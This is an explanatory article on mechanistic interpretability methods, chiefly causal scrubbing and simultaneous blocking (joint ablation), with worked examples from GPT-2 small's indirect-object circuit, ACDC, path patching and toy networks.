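# Causal scrubbing and simultaneous blocking: finding the causal structure of neural network computation

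## Neural networks as causal graphs

Causal scrubbing and simultaneous blocking are experimental techniques for finding out how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies such computations. Both techniques replace activations, the values that parts of a network produce on a given input, and measure how the output changes. In causal scrubbing, the experimenter states a hypothesis about the computation, then randomly makes all the replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. In simultaneous blocking, the experimenter disables two or more parts of the network in the same run. This technique has no standard name and is also called joint ablation, co-ablation or knockout.

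The simplest experiment of this kind disables one part of the network and checks whether a behaviour survives. If the behaviour breaks, the part mattered. If it survives, the part may be idle on this task, or it may do work that another part also does, so that the network can lose either one without any visible change. Testing parts one at a time can't distinguish these two cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names redundant pathways as one reason researchers find it hard to isolate a set of components that is strictly necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

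### What a transformer computes

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so a head at the last word can bring in information from a name near the beginning. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

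Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector they receive. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum is the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after the last layer is

h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂)

where h₀ is the embedding, a₁ the summed output of the heads in layer 1, m₁ the output of that layer's MLP, and so on. A final matrix converts the sum into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities.

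*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that, because the stream is additive, information that a component has added stays there unless a later component actively removes it. A head in layer 2 can therefore influence layer 11 directly. If each of the 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs is treated as a block that a route can pass through or skip, there are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, routes from embedding to output even at a single position. Some of these routes probably carry the same information.

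### Why the graph is causal

A computational graph represents a computation, with operations as nodes and with edges that show which outputs feed which operations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026) that a network's computational graph is by definition the full causal graph of how its inputs become outputs. In medicine or economics, by contrast, the causal graph is a hypothesis and may omit causes that nobody measured. A network's full graph is far too big to serve as an explanation, so researchers look for a much smaller graph that accounts for one behaviour. A circuit is a proposed graph of this kind, consisting of a subset of the network's components and connections.

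Interventions on a neural network are also exact. An experimenter can set one activation to a chosen value, let everything downstream recompute, and attribute the whole difference in output to that one change. A doctor who gives a patient one drug cannot observe what another drug would have done to the same patient at the same moment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, observe that neural networks avoid this problem because an experimenter can run the network again on the same input with any change.

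A common older method is probing, which trains a small classifier to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it, so Vig and colleagues classify probing as correlational. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the internal representation of a word, feeding the cleaned representation to the layer that predicts words, and measuring the change in the predictions. It reports that high probing performance does not mean that the model uses the property for its main task.

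*Before the Choice* (2026) notes, in a discussion of probing, that the input to a deterministic network fixes every activation. A hidden state therefore cannot hold information that the complete input lacked, and we should expect to find traces of the input in many places. Finding the same fact at two nodes with a probe does not show whether the output depends on both, on one, or on neither.

### Blocking and patching

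A channel is any node, edge or path through which information about the input can reach the output. Blocking a channel means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the channel's average activation over a reference set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses the channel's activation on another, randomly chosen input. The choice of value can change the result, and researchers disagree about which is right.

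Activation patching is the more general operation of copying an activation from one run into another and measuring the change in output. It usually needs two prompts that differ in one respect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. The experimenter runs the network on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. The experimenter then runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its stored clean value. If the output changes back to "Paris", that component's clean activation carried enough information to restore the answer.

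We can also copy an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one and check whether the model still answers "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising, and call copying from the clean run into the corrupted one denoising. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Both methods can only detect components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both prompts above ask for the location of a landmark, so a component that only represents "the answer is a place" has much the same activation in both, and patching it has little effect.

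Heimersheim and Nanda show that noising and denoising are not symmetric, using a toy circuit in which two components, A and B, feed a third that produces the output.

| Rule for the output | Damage A alone in a clean run | Restore A alone in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B (AND) | Behaviour breaks | No change |
| Needs either A or B (OR) | No change | Behaviour returns |

The OR row is the simplest example of a component that matters but looks idle. Damaging one component at a time misses both A and B. Denoising, which restores one component at a time, finds both, so it solves the problem, at least in this toy circuit.

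Restoring one component in a corrupted run can miss a component that matters when the output depends on a mix of AND and OR conditions. Suppose the output needs a component D and at least one of A and B. Damaging A in a clean run changes nothing, because B still works. Restoring A in a corrupted run also changes nothing, because D is still corrupted. A therefore appears irrelevant in both tests, although its role in the computation is the same. Damaging A and B in the same run, which is simultaneous blocking, does break the behaviour. This is about the smallest case where single patches fail.

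Denoising has another limit in deep networks. In the clean run, a component in a late layer computes its activation from clean inputs, so copying that activation into a corrupted run can restore the result of the whole earlier computation at once. When the behaviour returns, the experimenter learns that the information passes through that component, but little about how it got there.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

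An input can affect a network's output by more than one route. In causal inference, a part of the network that carries some of this effect is called a mediator. Vig and colleagues took the idea from the study of medical treatments and applied it to gender bias in GPT-2. In one of their examples, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the output measured is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". An experiment can be described with three nodes: the word "nurse", a single neuron as the candidate mediator, and the output ratio. The intervention changes "nurse" to "man".

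- The **total effect** is the change in the ratio when the word changes and everything downstream follows.
- The **direct effect** is the change when the word becomes "man" but the experimenter holds the neuron at the value it had for "nurse".
- The **indirect effect** is the change when the word stays "nurse" but the experimenter sets the neuron to the value it would have had for "man".

With "nurse", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues express effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Measuring the indirect effect is an activation patching experiment in which the neuron's activation comes from one run and everything before it comes from the other.

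The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose that, in the same three-node graph, the mediator copies the input, and the output is 1 if either the input or the copy is on, and 0 otherwise. Switching the input from on to off changes the output from 1 to 0, so the total effect is −1. But the direct effect is 0 because the copy stays on, and the indirect effect is 0 because the input stays on. When the input switches from off to on, the direct and indirect effects are each 1, so they sum to 2, while the total effect is 1.

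Only experiments can show how often trained networks behave like this. In the GPT-2 experiments, the total gender-bias effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the model is non-linear. This is some evidence against assuming duplication everywhere, though it concerns only one behaviour.

### Measuring the output

Researchers often measure a model's performance by loss, accuracy or logit difference. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, averaged over many inputs, so lower is better. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model's top answer is right. Logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a particular wrong one, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers often rescale logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda do, so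 that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1.

The choice of measure alone can produce a null result. If blocking a component makes the right answer less likely but leaves it the model's top choice, accuracy does not change and the component appears to have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit difference for exploratory work partly because it captures such partial effects. It also suits the residual stream, where components add their outputs together and their contributions to the logit difference therefore roughly add up. Probabilities are less convenient because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

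Logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted run tends to favour the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model and makes the logits of all its answers more equal will raise the score, which can be mistaken for restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual logits as well.

### The indirect-object task

Several of the experiments on language models use the same small task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John", the subject, which occurs twice. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

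Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. At that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John", but the mean probability of the correct name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for GPT-2 small. This is presumably lower than 99.3% because the correct name must be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

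For blocking, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, taking the averages over sentences that follow the same templates but contain three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name occurs twice. Using this and other interventions, they found a circuit of 26 attention heads that roughly carries out three steps: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The heads that perform the last step are the name movers.

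Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of the circuit, which is awkward given their own preliminary tests. When they blocked any single MLP other than the one in the first layer, the model still did the task well. When they blocked all eleven MLPs after the first layer together, it could no longer do the task at all. The MLPs may duplicate one another's work, or each may make a small contribution that the model can spare one at a time. It is also possible that replacing all eleven at once distorts the residual stream so badly that the attention heads stop working properly. Wang and colleagues did not try to decide between these explanations and left the role of the MLPs to future work.

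## How causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis

Wang and colleagues devised their own tests for the indirect-object circuit, and other researchers did the same for the circuits they studied. This makes it hard to compare explanations or to tell how complete each one is. In December 2022 Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a test that follows mechanically from the hypothesis. Their paper, *Causal Scrubbing*, compares the goal to property-based testing in software, where a program automatically checks that a stated property holds.

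Suppose the hypothesis is that a component only detects whether a number is above 3. Replacing its activation for 5 with its activation for 8 should then leave the network's performance unchanged. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can in one run, then repeats the run with new random choices. If the network performs as well as before, the hypothesis passes. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later wrote in the comments on Redwood Research's post that he saw no simpler way to get a single number for a whole explanation than to apply every intervention at once.

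### The form of a hypothesis

The behaviour to explain is the mean of f(x) over a dataset, where f is a function that assigns a number to each input x. To explain why a model performs well, the researcher includes the correct label in x and both the model and the loss calculation in f, so that f(x) is the model's loss on that example.

A hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph of the network, which must give the same result as f on every possible input.
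- I is the interpretation, a computational graph of the steps that the researcher thinks the network carries out.
- c is a map that assigns a node of G to each node of I.

Each graph has one input node and one output node, and c must map input to input and output to output. It must also map different nodes of I to different nodes of G. Wherever I has an edge from u to v, G must have an edge from c(u) to c(v). These conditions make c an injective graph homomorphism, so G contains a copy of I. If the hypothesis is true, the nodes and edges of G outside this copy are unimportant for the behaviour.

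The map only pairs nodes, with no rule for translating a value in I, such as "yes", into an activation in G. The interpretation doesn't have to solve the task perfectly. If I is a rough heuristic that gives wrong answers on some inputs, the hypothesis implies that the network gets those inputs wrong too.

Researchers usually rewrite G before they define c. They can write the residual stream as a sum with one term for each head, or duplicate a node whose output serves two purposes. They can also test a guess φ about what an MLP computes by writing

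MLP(x) = φ(x) + (MLP(x) − φ(x))

and proposing that only the first term matters. If the guess is poor, the second term contains something the network needs, and randomising it does damage. All these rewrites leave the function unchanged, but so does replacing the whole network with a table that lists its output for every input, which explains nothing. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work, call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach.

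### One scrubbed run

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a small network that reads three numbers and whose output should match a true-or-false label. Components A, B and C feed a fourth component, D. The hypothesis is that A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is, and D computes whether A or B output true. The hypothesis also treats C and the third number as irrelevant to the output.

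The algorithm draws a random reference input from the dataset and works backwards from the output. At each node it looks at the node's parents in G, which are the nodes that feed it. What it does next depends on whether the interpretation includes the connection:

- For an important parent, the algorithm draws a new input at random from those that agree with the current reference on the parent's value in I. The new input becomes the reference for that parent, and the procedure repeats from there.
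- For the unimportant parents, the algorithm draws one input from the whole dataset, with no condition. All the unimportant parents of that node take their activations from an ordinary run on this one input.

When the algorithm reaches the input node, it returns the current reference. Each component of the network then computes its activation from its parents' outputs. The procedure uses resampling ablation, which Redwood Research prefers to zero or mean ablation because it keeps each activation within its usual range.

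Suppose the first reference is (5, 6, 7), with the label "true", and the algorithm draws (8, 0, 4) to replace it at D. The two inputs agree at D because each has at least one of its first two numbers above 3. The draws for A and B then have to agree with (8, 0, 4) instead of (5, 6, 7). The rows after the first show one possible set of draws.

| Place in the network | What the new input must have | Input drawn | Part used |
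|---|---|---|---|
| D | First or second number above 3 | (8, 0, 4) | Reference for A and B |
| A | First number above 3, like (8, 0, 4) | (9, 1, 2) | Reference for A's inputs |
| B | Second number not above 3, like (8, 0, 4) | (1, 2, 6) | Reference for B's inputs |
| C | No condition | (3, 9, 5) | All of it |
| First number into A | First number 9 | (9, 8, 8) | 9 |
| Other numbers into A | No condition | (6, 4, 1) | 4 and 1 |
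| Second number into B | Second number 2 | (5, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Other numbers into B | No condition | (7, 5, 8) | 7 and 8 |

A therefore computes its activation from (9, 4, 1), B from (7, 2, 8) and C from (3, 9, 5). D combines the three activations, and the output node compares the result with the label. The label is still "true" because it is an important parent of the output. If the hypothesis is right, D's activation still means "yes" and the loss barely changes.

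Each replacement tests part of the hypothesis. In (5, 6, 7), the first two numbers are both above 3, but only A's check succeeds in the scrubbed run. If D passed on the number of successful checks, and the output depended on that number, this run could produce the wrong output. The arbitrary 4 and 1 test whether A ignores the other two numbers. If A actually checked whether the first number was greater than the third, it would still output "yes" here, since 9 is greater than 1, but it would output "no" in a run that happened to draw a third number of 10. Because a single run may not reveal such an error, the algorithm repeats the procedure many times, averages f over the runs, and compares this average with the network's ordinary one.

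### Treeification and its cost

In the network's ordinary graph, the first number appears once and feeds several components. In the scrubbed run, it was 9 on the path to A, 7 on the path to B and 3 on the path to C. Redwood Research represents this by treeifying the graph, which means giving every path from input to output its own copy of the input. Replacing an activation is then the same as changing all the copies of the input upstream of it. A node that feeds two later nodes becomes two nodes, and the algorithm can draw different inputs for each.

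Treeification lets a hypothesis refer to particular paths. A head may supply useful information to one later head but not to another. The researcher can include the first connection in I and leave out the second. The scrubbed run then gives the two later heads different versions of the earlier head's output, whereas blocking the earlier head itself would affect both.

The drawback is that an interpretation can have a very large number of paths. An interpretation with ten layers of two nodes, in which each node feeds both nodes of the next layer, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths from input to output. With twenty layers it would have more than a million. The amount of computation depends on the size of I rather than the size of the whole network, because the algorithm gets all of a node's unimportant parents from one ordinary run. Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about a small network that checks parentheses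 combined up to 51 inputs in a run, which is manageable. But in reply to a question under the post, Redwood Research confirmed that in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the approach as often intractable for this reason and leaves treeified experiments out of its comparison of methods.

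Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by considering only very simple hypotheses. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), searches for a circuit instead of testing one that a researcher supplies. It starts with the full graph and works from output to input. At each edge it overwrites the activation with one from a second prompt in which the task is absent, and measures how much further the output moves from that of the original network. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If H is the part of the graph that the search has not yet removed, ACDC permanently removes the edge when

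KL(G‖H without the edge) − KL(G‖H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

ACDC grew out of causal scrubbing, and each subgraph H is a restricted hypothesis in which a path either matters completely or doesn't matter at all. A node that matters has a different value for every input, so no other input matches the reference input there and causal scrubbing can't substitute one. Everything else takes its activation from the same second prompt. Two inputs are therefore enough to test any such hypothesis, and the graph does not need to be converted into a tree.

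ACDC takes a lot of compute because it has to try so many edges, about 32,000 in GPT-2 small. One of its test tasks uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. On this task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The order in which ACDC tries the edges can change the result, as it did in one experiment.

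Because ACDC restricts the hypotheses it considers, it can find that A matters to D but can't test whether A represents "the first number is above 3". Conmy and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary, with ACDC making a coarse first search and causal scrubbing then testing what information each node carries.

### Shared or separate random inputs

ACDC takes all unimportant activations from a single second prompt, whereas causal scrubbing samples a new prompt for each node that has unimportant parents. The two methods therefore test different hypotheses.

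The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a graph with four unimportant nodes, where R and S feed a node V, and X and Y feed a node Z. An experimenter could take all four activations from one random input, use one input for R and S and another for X and Y, or use four separate inputs. Suppose R and S add irrelevant amounts to V that always cancel, so S subtracts 5 whenever R adds 5. If both activations come from the same random input, they still cancel and V works normally. But if they come from different inputs, R may add 5 while S subtracts 2, leaving V off by 3.

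With a shared input, the experiment tests whether V depends on the information R and S together carry about the current input. With separate inputs, it also tests whether V depends on the correlation between them. Separate draws allow more combinations, so they correspond to a more specific hypothesis, which is easier to refute.

By default, causal scrubbing shares one random input among the unimportant parents of a single node. If it drew a separate input for every unimportant node, the result would depend on how the researcher happened to draw the graph. For example, an attention layer can be one node or twelve, one for each head, without any change to what the network computes, but drawing twelve independent inputs is a very different intervention from drawing one. Redwood's researchers also thought that the network needed some of the usual correlations between its activations to work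 properly, though they weren't sure which ones. Researchers who want a different arrangement can merge or split nodes in G.

### The maximum-entropy theorem

Once the researcher has chosen the graphs, they have no further say in which inputs the algorithm combines. Chan and colleagues prove that it uses the most random combination compatible with the hypothesis. They measure randomness by entropy, which is 0 for a quantity that never varies and highest when all its values are equally likely.

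The proof uses a treeified graph with n copies of the input. It also adds the unimportant nodes to I and gives them a constant value, so that any input can replace any other at those nodes. Let P be the distribution of the data, and let P̃ be the joint distribution of the n inputs that causal scrubbing assigns to the copies, which may all differ.

Chan and colleagues first prove, as a lemma, that every node of I receives each combination of values as often as it would if all n copies held the same input drawn from P. For example, if 30% of the inputs in the dataset have a first number above 3 and a second number of 3 or less, then D receives "yes" from A and "no" from B in 30% of scrubbed runs.

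We can see why by following the draws backwards from the output. The first reference is drawn from P. If the reference at some later point also follows P, then so does the input drawn for its parent. The algorithm in effect sorts the dataset into classes of inputs that share a value at that parent, and draws evenly from the class that contains the current reference. Because the current reference follows P, the algorithm chooses each class as often as it occurs in the data. The new input therefore follows P as well, and the same argument applies at the next step.

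The theorem is that, of all the ways to fill the n copies that satisfy the lemma at every node, P̃ has the highest entropy. For the proof, imagine a line that cuts across the tree and separates the output from the inputs. At first it crosses the edges that enter the output node, where the lemma already fixes the distribution and there is nothing left to maximise. Now move the line past one node at a time towards the inputs. Let x be the values that enter the node, y the value that leaves it, and z the values on all the other edges that the line crosses. Because y is a function of x,

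H(x, z) = H(y, z) + H(x) − H(y) − MI(x; z | y)

where H is entropy and MI(x; z | y) is the information that x and z give about each other to someone who already knows y.

The lemma fixes H(x) and H(y), and H(y, z) is already known to be maximal from the line's previous position. The last term is never negative, and under causal scrubbing it is 0 because the algorithm uses only y, not z, to draw the inputs behind x. H(x, z) is therefore also maximal. Repeating this step moves the line all the way to the inputs. If the number of possible inputs is finite, P̃ is the only distribution that reaches the maximum.

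In the toy network, scrubbing therefore preserves any correlation between the answers of A and B but removes every other correlation between the first and second numbers. If large first numbers tend to come with large second numbers, and the network uses this in a way the two checks don't capture, scrubbing should lower its performance.

Chan and colleagues also show that the entropy of the scrubbed inputs equals the entropy of the output plus all the information that the nodes of I discard. If A and B each answer "yes" half the time, independently, D receives 2 bits of information. D answers "yes" three quarters of the time, so its answer carries about 0.81 bits and D discards about 1.19. When the nodes in a hypothesis discard more information, scrubbing randomises the inputs more, and it is harder for the network to keep its performance by luck. But the theorem holds for each way of drawing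 G, so researchers can't use it to choose between them.

### Loss recovered

Redwood Research reports its results as the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L_original is the network's ordinary loss, and L_scrubbed is its average loss over the scrubbed runs. L_shuffled is the loss after the experimenter randomly reassigns the correct labels among the network's outputs. Causal scrubbing gives the same loss for the trivial hypothesis that the network's output is unrelated to its input, so that hypothesis scores 0%.

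For example, suppose half the answers in a yes-or-no task are "yes", and a network always gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%. Its loss is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. With shuffled labels, it is confidently wrong half the time. The loss on each mistake is −ln 0.001, or about 6.908, so the average loss is 3.454. If the scrubbed network is just as confident but gives the wrong answer in 10% of runs, its loss is 0.692, and the loss recovered is (3.454 − 0.692) / (3.454 − 0.001), or 80%.

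A predictor that ignores the input and always gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693, which also comes to 80%. It scores this high because the zero point of the scale is the network's loss on shuffled labels, which is much worse than 0.693 because shuffling heavily penalises confident answers. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the researchers have explained four fifths of the behaviour. *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction and presents it as an aid for comparing losses.

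Shlegeris later wrote that he had been substantially mistaken in thinking he knew what "loss explained" meant. He wrote that a result of 95% would incline him to think an explanation was basically right, but that with much lower figures he could not tell whether it was fundamentally wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing.

The percentage can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100. It exceeds 100% when the scrubbed network does better than the original, which can happen if some component pushes the output away from the right answer on this dataset and the replacements disrupt it. With a shuffled loss of 4.5 and an original loss of 0.5, a scrubbed loss of 0.3 gives 105%, and a scrubbed loss of 5 gives −12.5%. A result above 100% suggests that the hypothesis is missing something, because a correct and complete one would reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its successes.

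The scrubbed network that was right 90% of the time and the uninformed predictor had almost exactly the same average loss. Matching an average is a weaker test than matching outputs one by one, because the scrubbed network can get worse on some inputs and better on others. The appendix describes a case constructed to show this. One neuron stores two variables, so each interferes with the network's readout of the other. The hypothesis explains the clean part of the signal and treats the interference as unimportant. Scrubbing then replaces the interference with interference from other random inputs, which moves the errors to different examples but leaves the average loss about the same.

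Chan and colleagues at Redwood deliberately chose to compare averages. If noise partly drives a network's behaviour, a test that compared full distributions of outputs would require them to explain the noise. They would even have to explain the outputs of a network with random weights, which does nothing of interest. They add that matching the full distribution wouldn't prove a hypothesis about the network's internals either. That seems correct, but comparing full distributions could still catch errors that cancel out in an average.

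### What a pass and a fail license

Each node of I divides the dataset into classes of inputs that have the same value at that node. Causal scrubbing tests whether the inputs within a class are interchangeable at the matching node of G. The test does not depend on how the network stores the value. A could represent "above 3" with an activation of 1, an activation of −40 or a pattern across a thousand neurons. The questions "Is the first number above 3?" and "Is the first number 3 or less?" divide the dataset in the same way, so the method cannot distinguish them. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset.

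According to Redwood Research, the claim under test is that the two matching nodes have the same classes, but the replacements check only one direction of this. If A ignored its input and always produced the same activation, every replacement at A would still be harmless. In the extreme case, a researcher can let I be a full copy of G in which every input has its own value at every node. That hypothesis permits no replacements, so it recovers exactly 100% even though it explains nothing. A pass is therefore evidence that the network doesn't need the distinctions the hypothesis leaves out, but not that it uses the ones the hypothesis includes. To test whether A's check matters, the researcher can scrub a second hypothesis that omits A and see whether performance falls.

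Causal scrubbing also compares the scrubbed network's performance only with its performance before scrubbing, never with the output of the interpretation I. Methods based on causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops into a general theory for interpretability, can compare the network's output with the interpretation's. They make a replacement in the network and the corresponding one in the interpretation, then check whether the two outputs change in the same way. Such a test can therefore include interventions that should change the answer.

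A hypothesis may also pass because the dataset contains no inputs that can test it. If it implies that two texts are interchangeable when they have a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317, each followed by a certain last name, then probably only one text in a large collection qualifies, and the algorithm can only replace that text's activations with themselves. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem because the method requires exact agreement, so an input with a value of 2.71 can't be swapped for one with 2.72.

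Even a demanding hypothesis can pass when it is false. For instance, scrubbing can break up a correlation that had been hurting performance, and the resulting improvement can hide damage elsewhere. Redwood Research therefore treats a pass as evidence for the hypothesis, but accepts that later findings can overturn it. As one remedy, it proposes letting an adversary add whatever detail to the hypothesis changes the scrubbed result most, so that a researcher can't pass by leaving out an important mechanism.

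A failed test shows that the network needs some information or correlation that the hypothesis leaves out. It doesn't show which one, because the algorithm makes all the replacements at once. Researchers can locate the fault by starting with broad claims, such as which heads matter, then adding more specific claims about what each head computes and seeing where the loss recovered drops. It is unclear how large a drop should count against a hypothesis. The algorithm makes only replacements that would be harmless if the hypothesis were true, yet researchers accept hypotheses that recover less than 100%. Redwood Research acknowledges this inconsistency.

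## How several activations are blocked at once

Causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes, whereas simultaneous blocking needs only a list of channels that might carry the information a behaviour depends on.

### One blocked run

Suppose a researcher suspects that three heads in GPT-2 small carry the name "Mary" to the last word of the indirect-object sentence about Mary and John. The experiment has five steps:

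1. List the candidate channels, in this case the outputs of the three heads at the last word.
2. Run the network on a sentence with other names and store those three outputs.
3. Run the original sentence, overwriting each head's output with its stored value.
4. Let the later layers recompute their activations, or hold some of them at the values they had in an ordinary run.
5. Compare the output with that of the ordinary run, and average the difference over many sentences.

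When one listed channel feeds another, step 3 also cuts the link between them. If the list includes a head in layer 9 and a head in layer 10 that reads from it, the layer 10 head outputs its stored value whatever happens in layer 9. The layer 9 head can then affect the result only through paths that bypass the layer 10 head.

The stored values for all the channels usually come from the same replacement prompt, which preserves their usual correlations. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three components that compute the same function and feed a node that averages their outputs. These are equivalent channels, meaning that they carry the same information and the network can lose one or more of them without any change in its output. If the stored values came from three different replacement prompts, the node would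 average unrelated values, a combination it would not normally receive.

### Recomputing or holding fixed

If the later layers recompute, the experiment measures the total effect of losing the channels, including how later components respond. Those components sometimes compensate for part of the loss within the same run, which is called self-repair. If the experimenter holds the later components fixed, they can't respond, and the experiment measures only the blocked channels' effect through the paths that can still change.

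Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later head adds 1.5 more than usual whenever the first one is missing. Blocking the first head lowers the logit difference by 2 if the experimenter holds the later head's output fixed, but by only 0.5 if the later head recomputes, because self-repair makes up the other 1.5. The drop of 2 measures how much the first head normally contributes, and the drop of 0.5 measures how much the network loses without it.

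Holding components fixed also hides any dependence between them. Wang and colleagues found that some of the later heads that write names to the output depend on the earlier ones. So when they patched a whole group of heads to study its effect on the name-writing heads, they let everything downstream recompute.

### Nodes, edges, paths and subspaces

Blocking a node replaces its output for every later component that reads it. Blocking an edge replaces the output for one reader only. We can see the difference in a two-layer network that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use as an example. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the network computes

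output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ triples its input, the ordinary input is 1 and the replacement input is 0.

| What the experimenter blocks | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 | 0 |
| The node f₀ | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 8 |
| Only the edge from f₀ to f₁ | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 6 |
| Only the edge from f₀ to the output | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | 2 |

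The two edge drops add up to the node drop because this network is linear. In real networks they may not, and whether researchers block nodes or edges can change how well a circuit scores. Wang and colleagues blocked every node outside their indirect-object circuit and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues blocked edges instead and found a median score well over 100% for the same circuit. They recommend blocking edges for any circuit defined by its edges.

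In a deeper network, a single edge belongs to many paths. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, blocks the route from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver without disturbing the sender's other routes. It takes four runs:

1. Run the original sentence and store all the activations.
2. Run the replacement sentence and store those too.
3. Run the original sentence with the sender set to its replacement value and every other head held at its original value. Record what the receiver would now compute.
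4. Run the original sentence once more, change only the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

MLPs recompute in the third run, so a "direct" path here may pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

Wang and colleagues used this method to trace the indirect-object circuit backwards from the output. They first made the final residual stream the receiver and found the name movers. A head compares a query vector, computed at the current word, with key vectors from earlier words to determine where it attends, and it copies information from the value vectors at those words. When they made the name movers' queries the receiver, they found four earlier heads with a large effect. Patching all four paths together made the name movers pay more attention to "John" and less to "Mary", which suggests that the four heads steer the name movers away from the repeated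 name.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths from input to output. They treeify the graph, then give the replacement input to every path in the set and the original input to the rest. They call this a special case of causal scrubbing that involves no claim about which inputs are interchangeable at a node.

One test of causal scrubbing used induction, in which a model that has read "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" predicts "athan" because those letters followed "N" earlier. The model tested had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, and two heads in the second layer performed most of the induction. According to the simplest explanation, the values of these two heads depend only on the token to be copied, their queries only on the current token, and their keys only on a first-layer head that passes on the previous token.

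The researchers blocked all the other paths into each of these inputs. They scored the results on a scale where 0% is as inaccurate as ignoring the two heads and 100% matches the original loss on every example. Blocking the extra paths into the values gave 64.1%, into the queries 48.7%, and into the keys 53.3%. Blocking all three groups together gave 28.2%. The shortfalls from 100% in the separate tests add up to about 134 points, but the joint shortfall is only about 72, so adding up the separate results does not predict the joint one. Reopening some of the paths eventually raised the score to 73.5%.

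Another kind of edge runs between two token positions. To stop a head from attending from the last word to "Mary", the experimenter sets the attention score for that pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. The remaining weights must sum to 1, so they grow. If the head gave "Mary" a weight of 0.6 and two other words 0.3 and 0.1, those two now get 0.75 and 0.25, and the head copies more from them. Information about the name can still reach the last word through a word in between, unless the experimenter blocks those edges as well.

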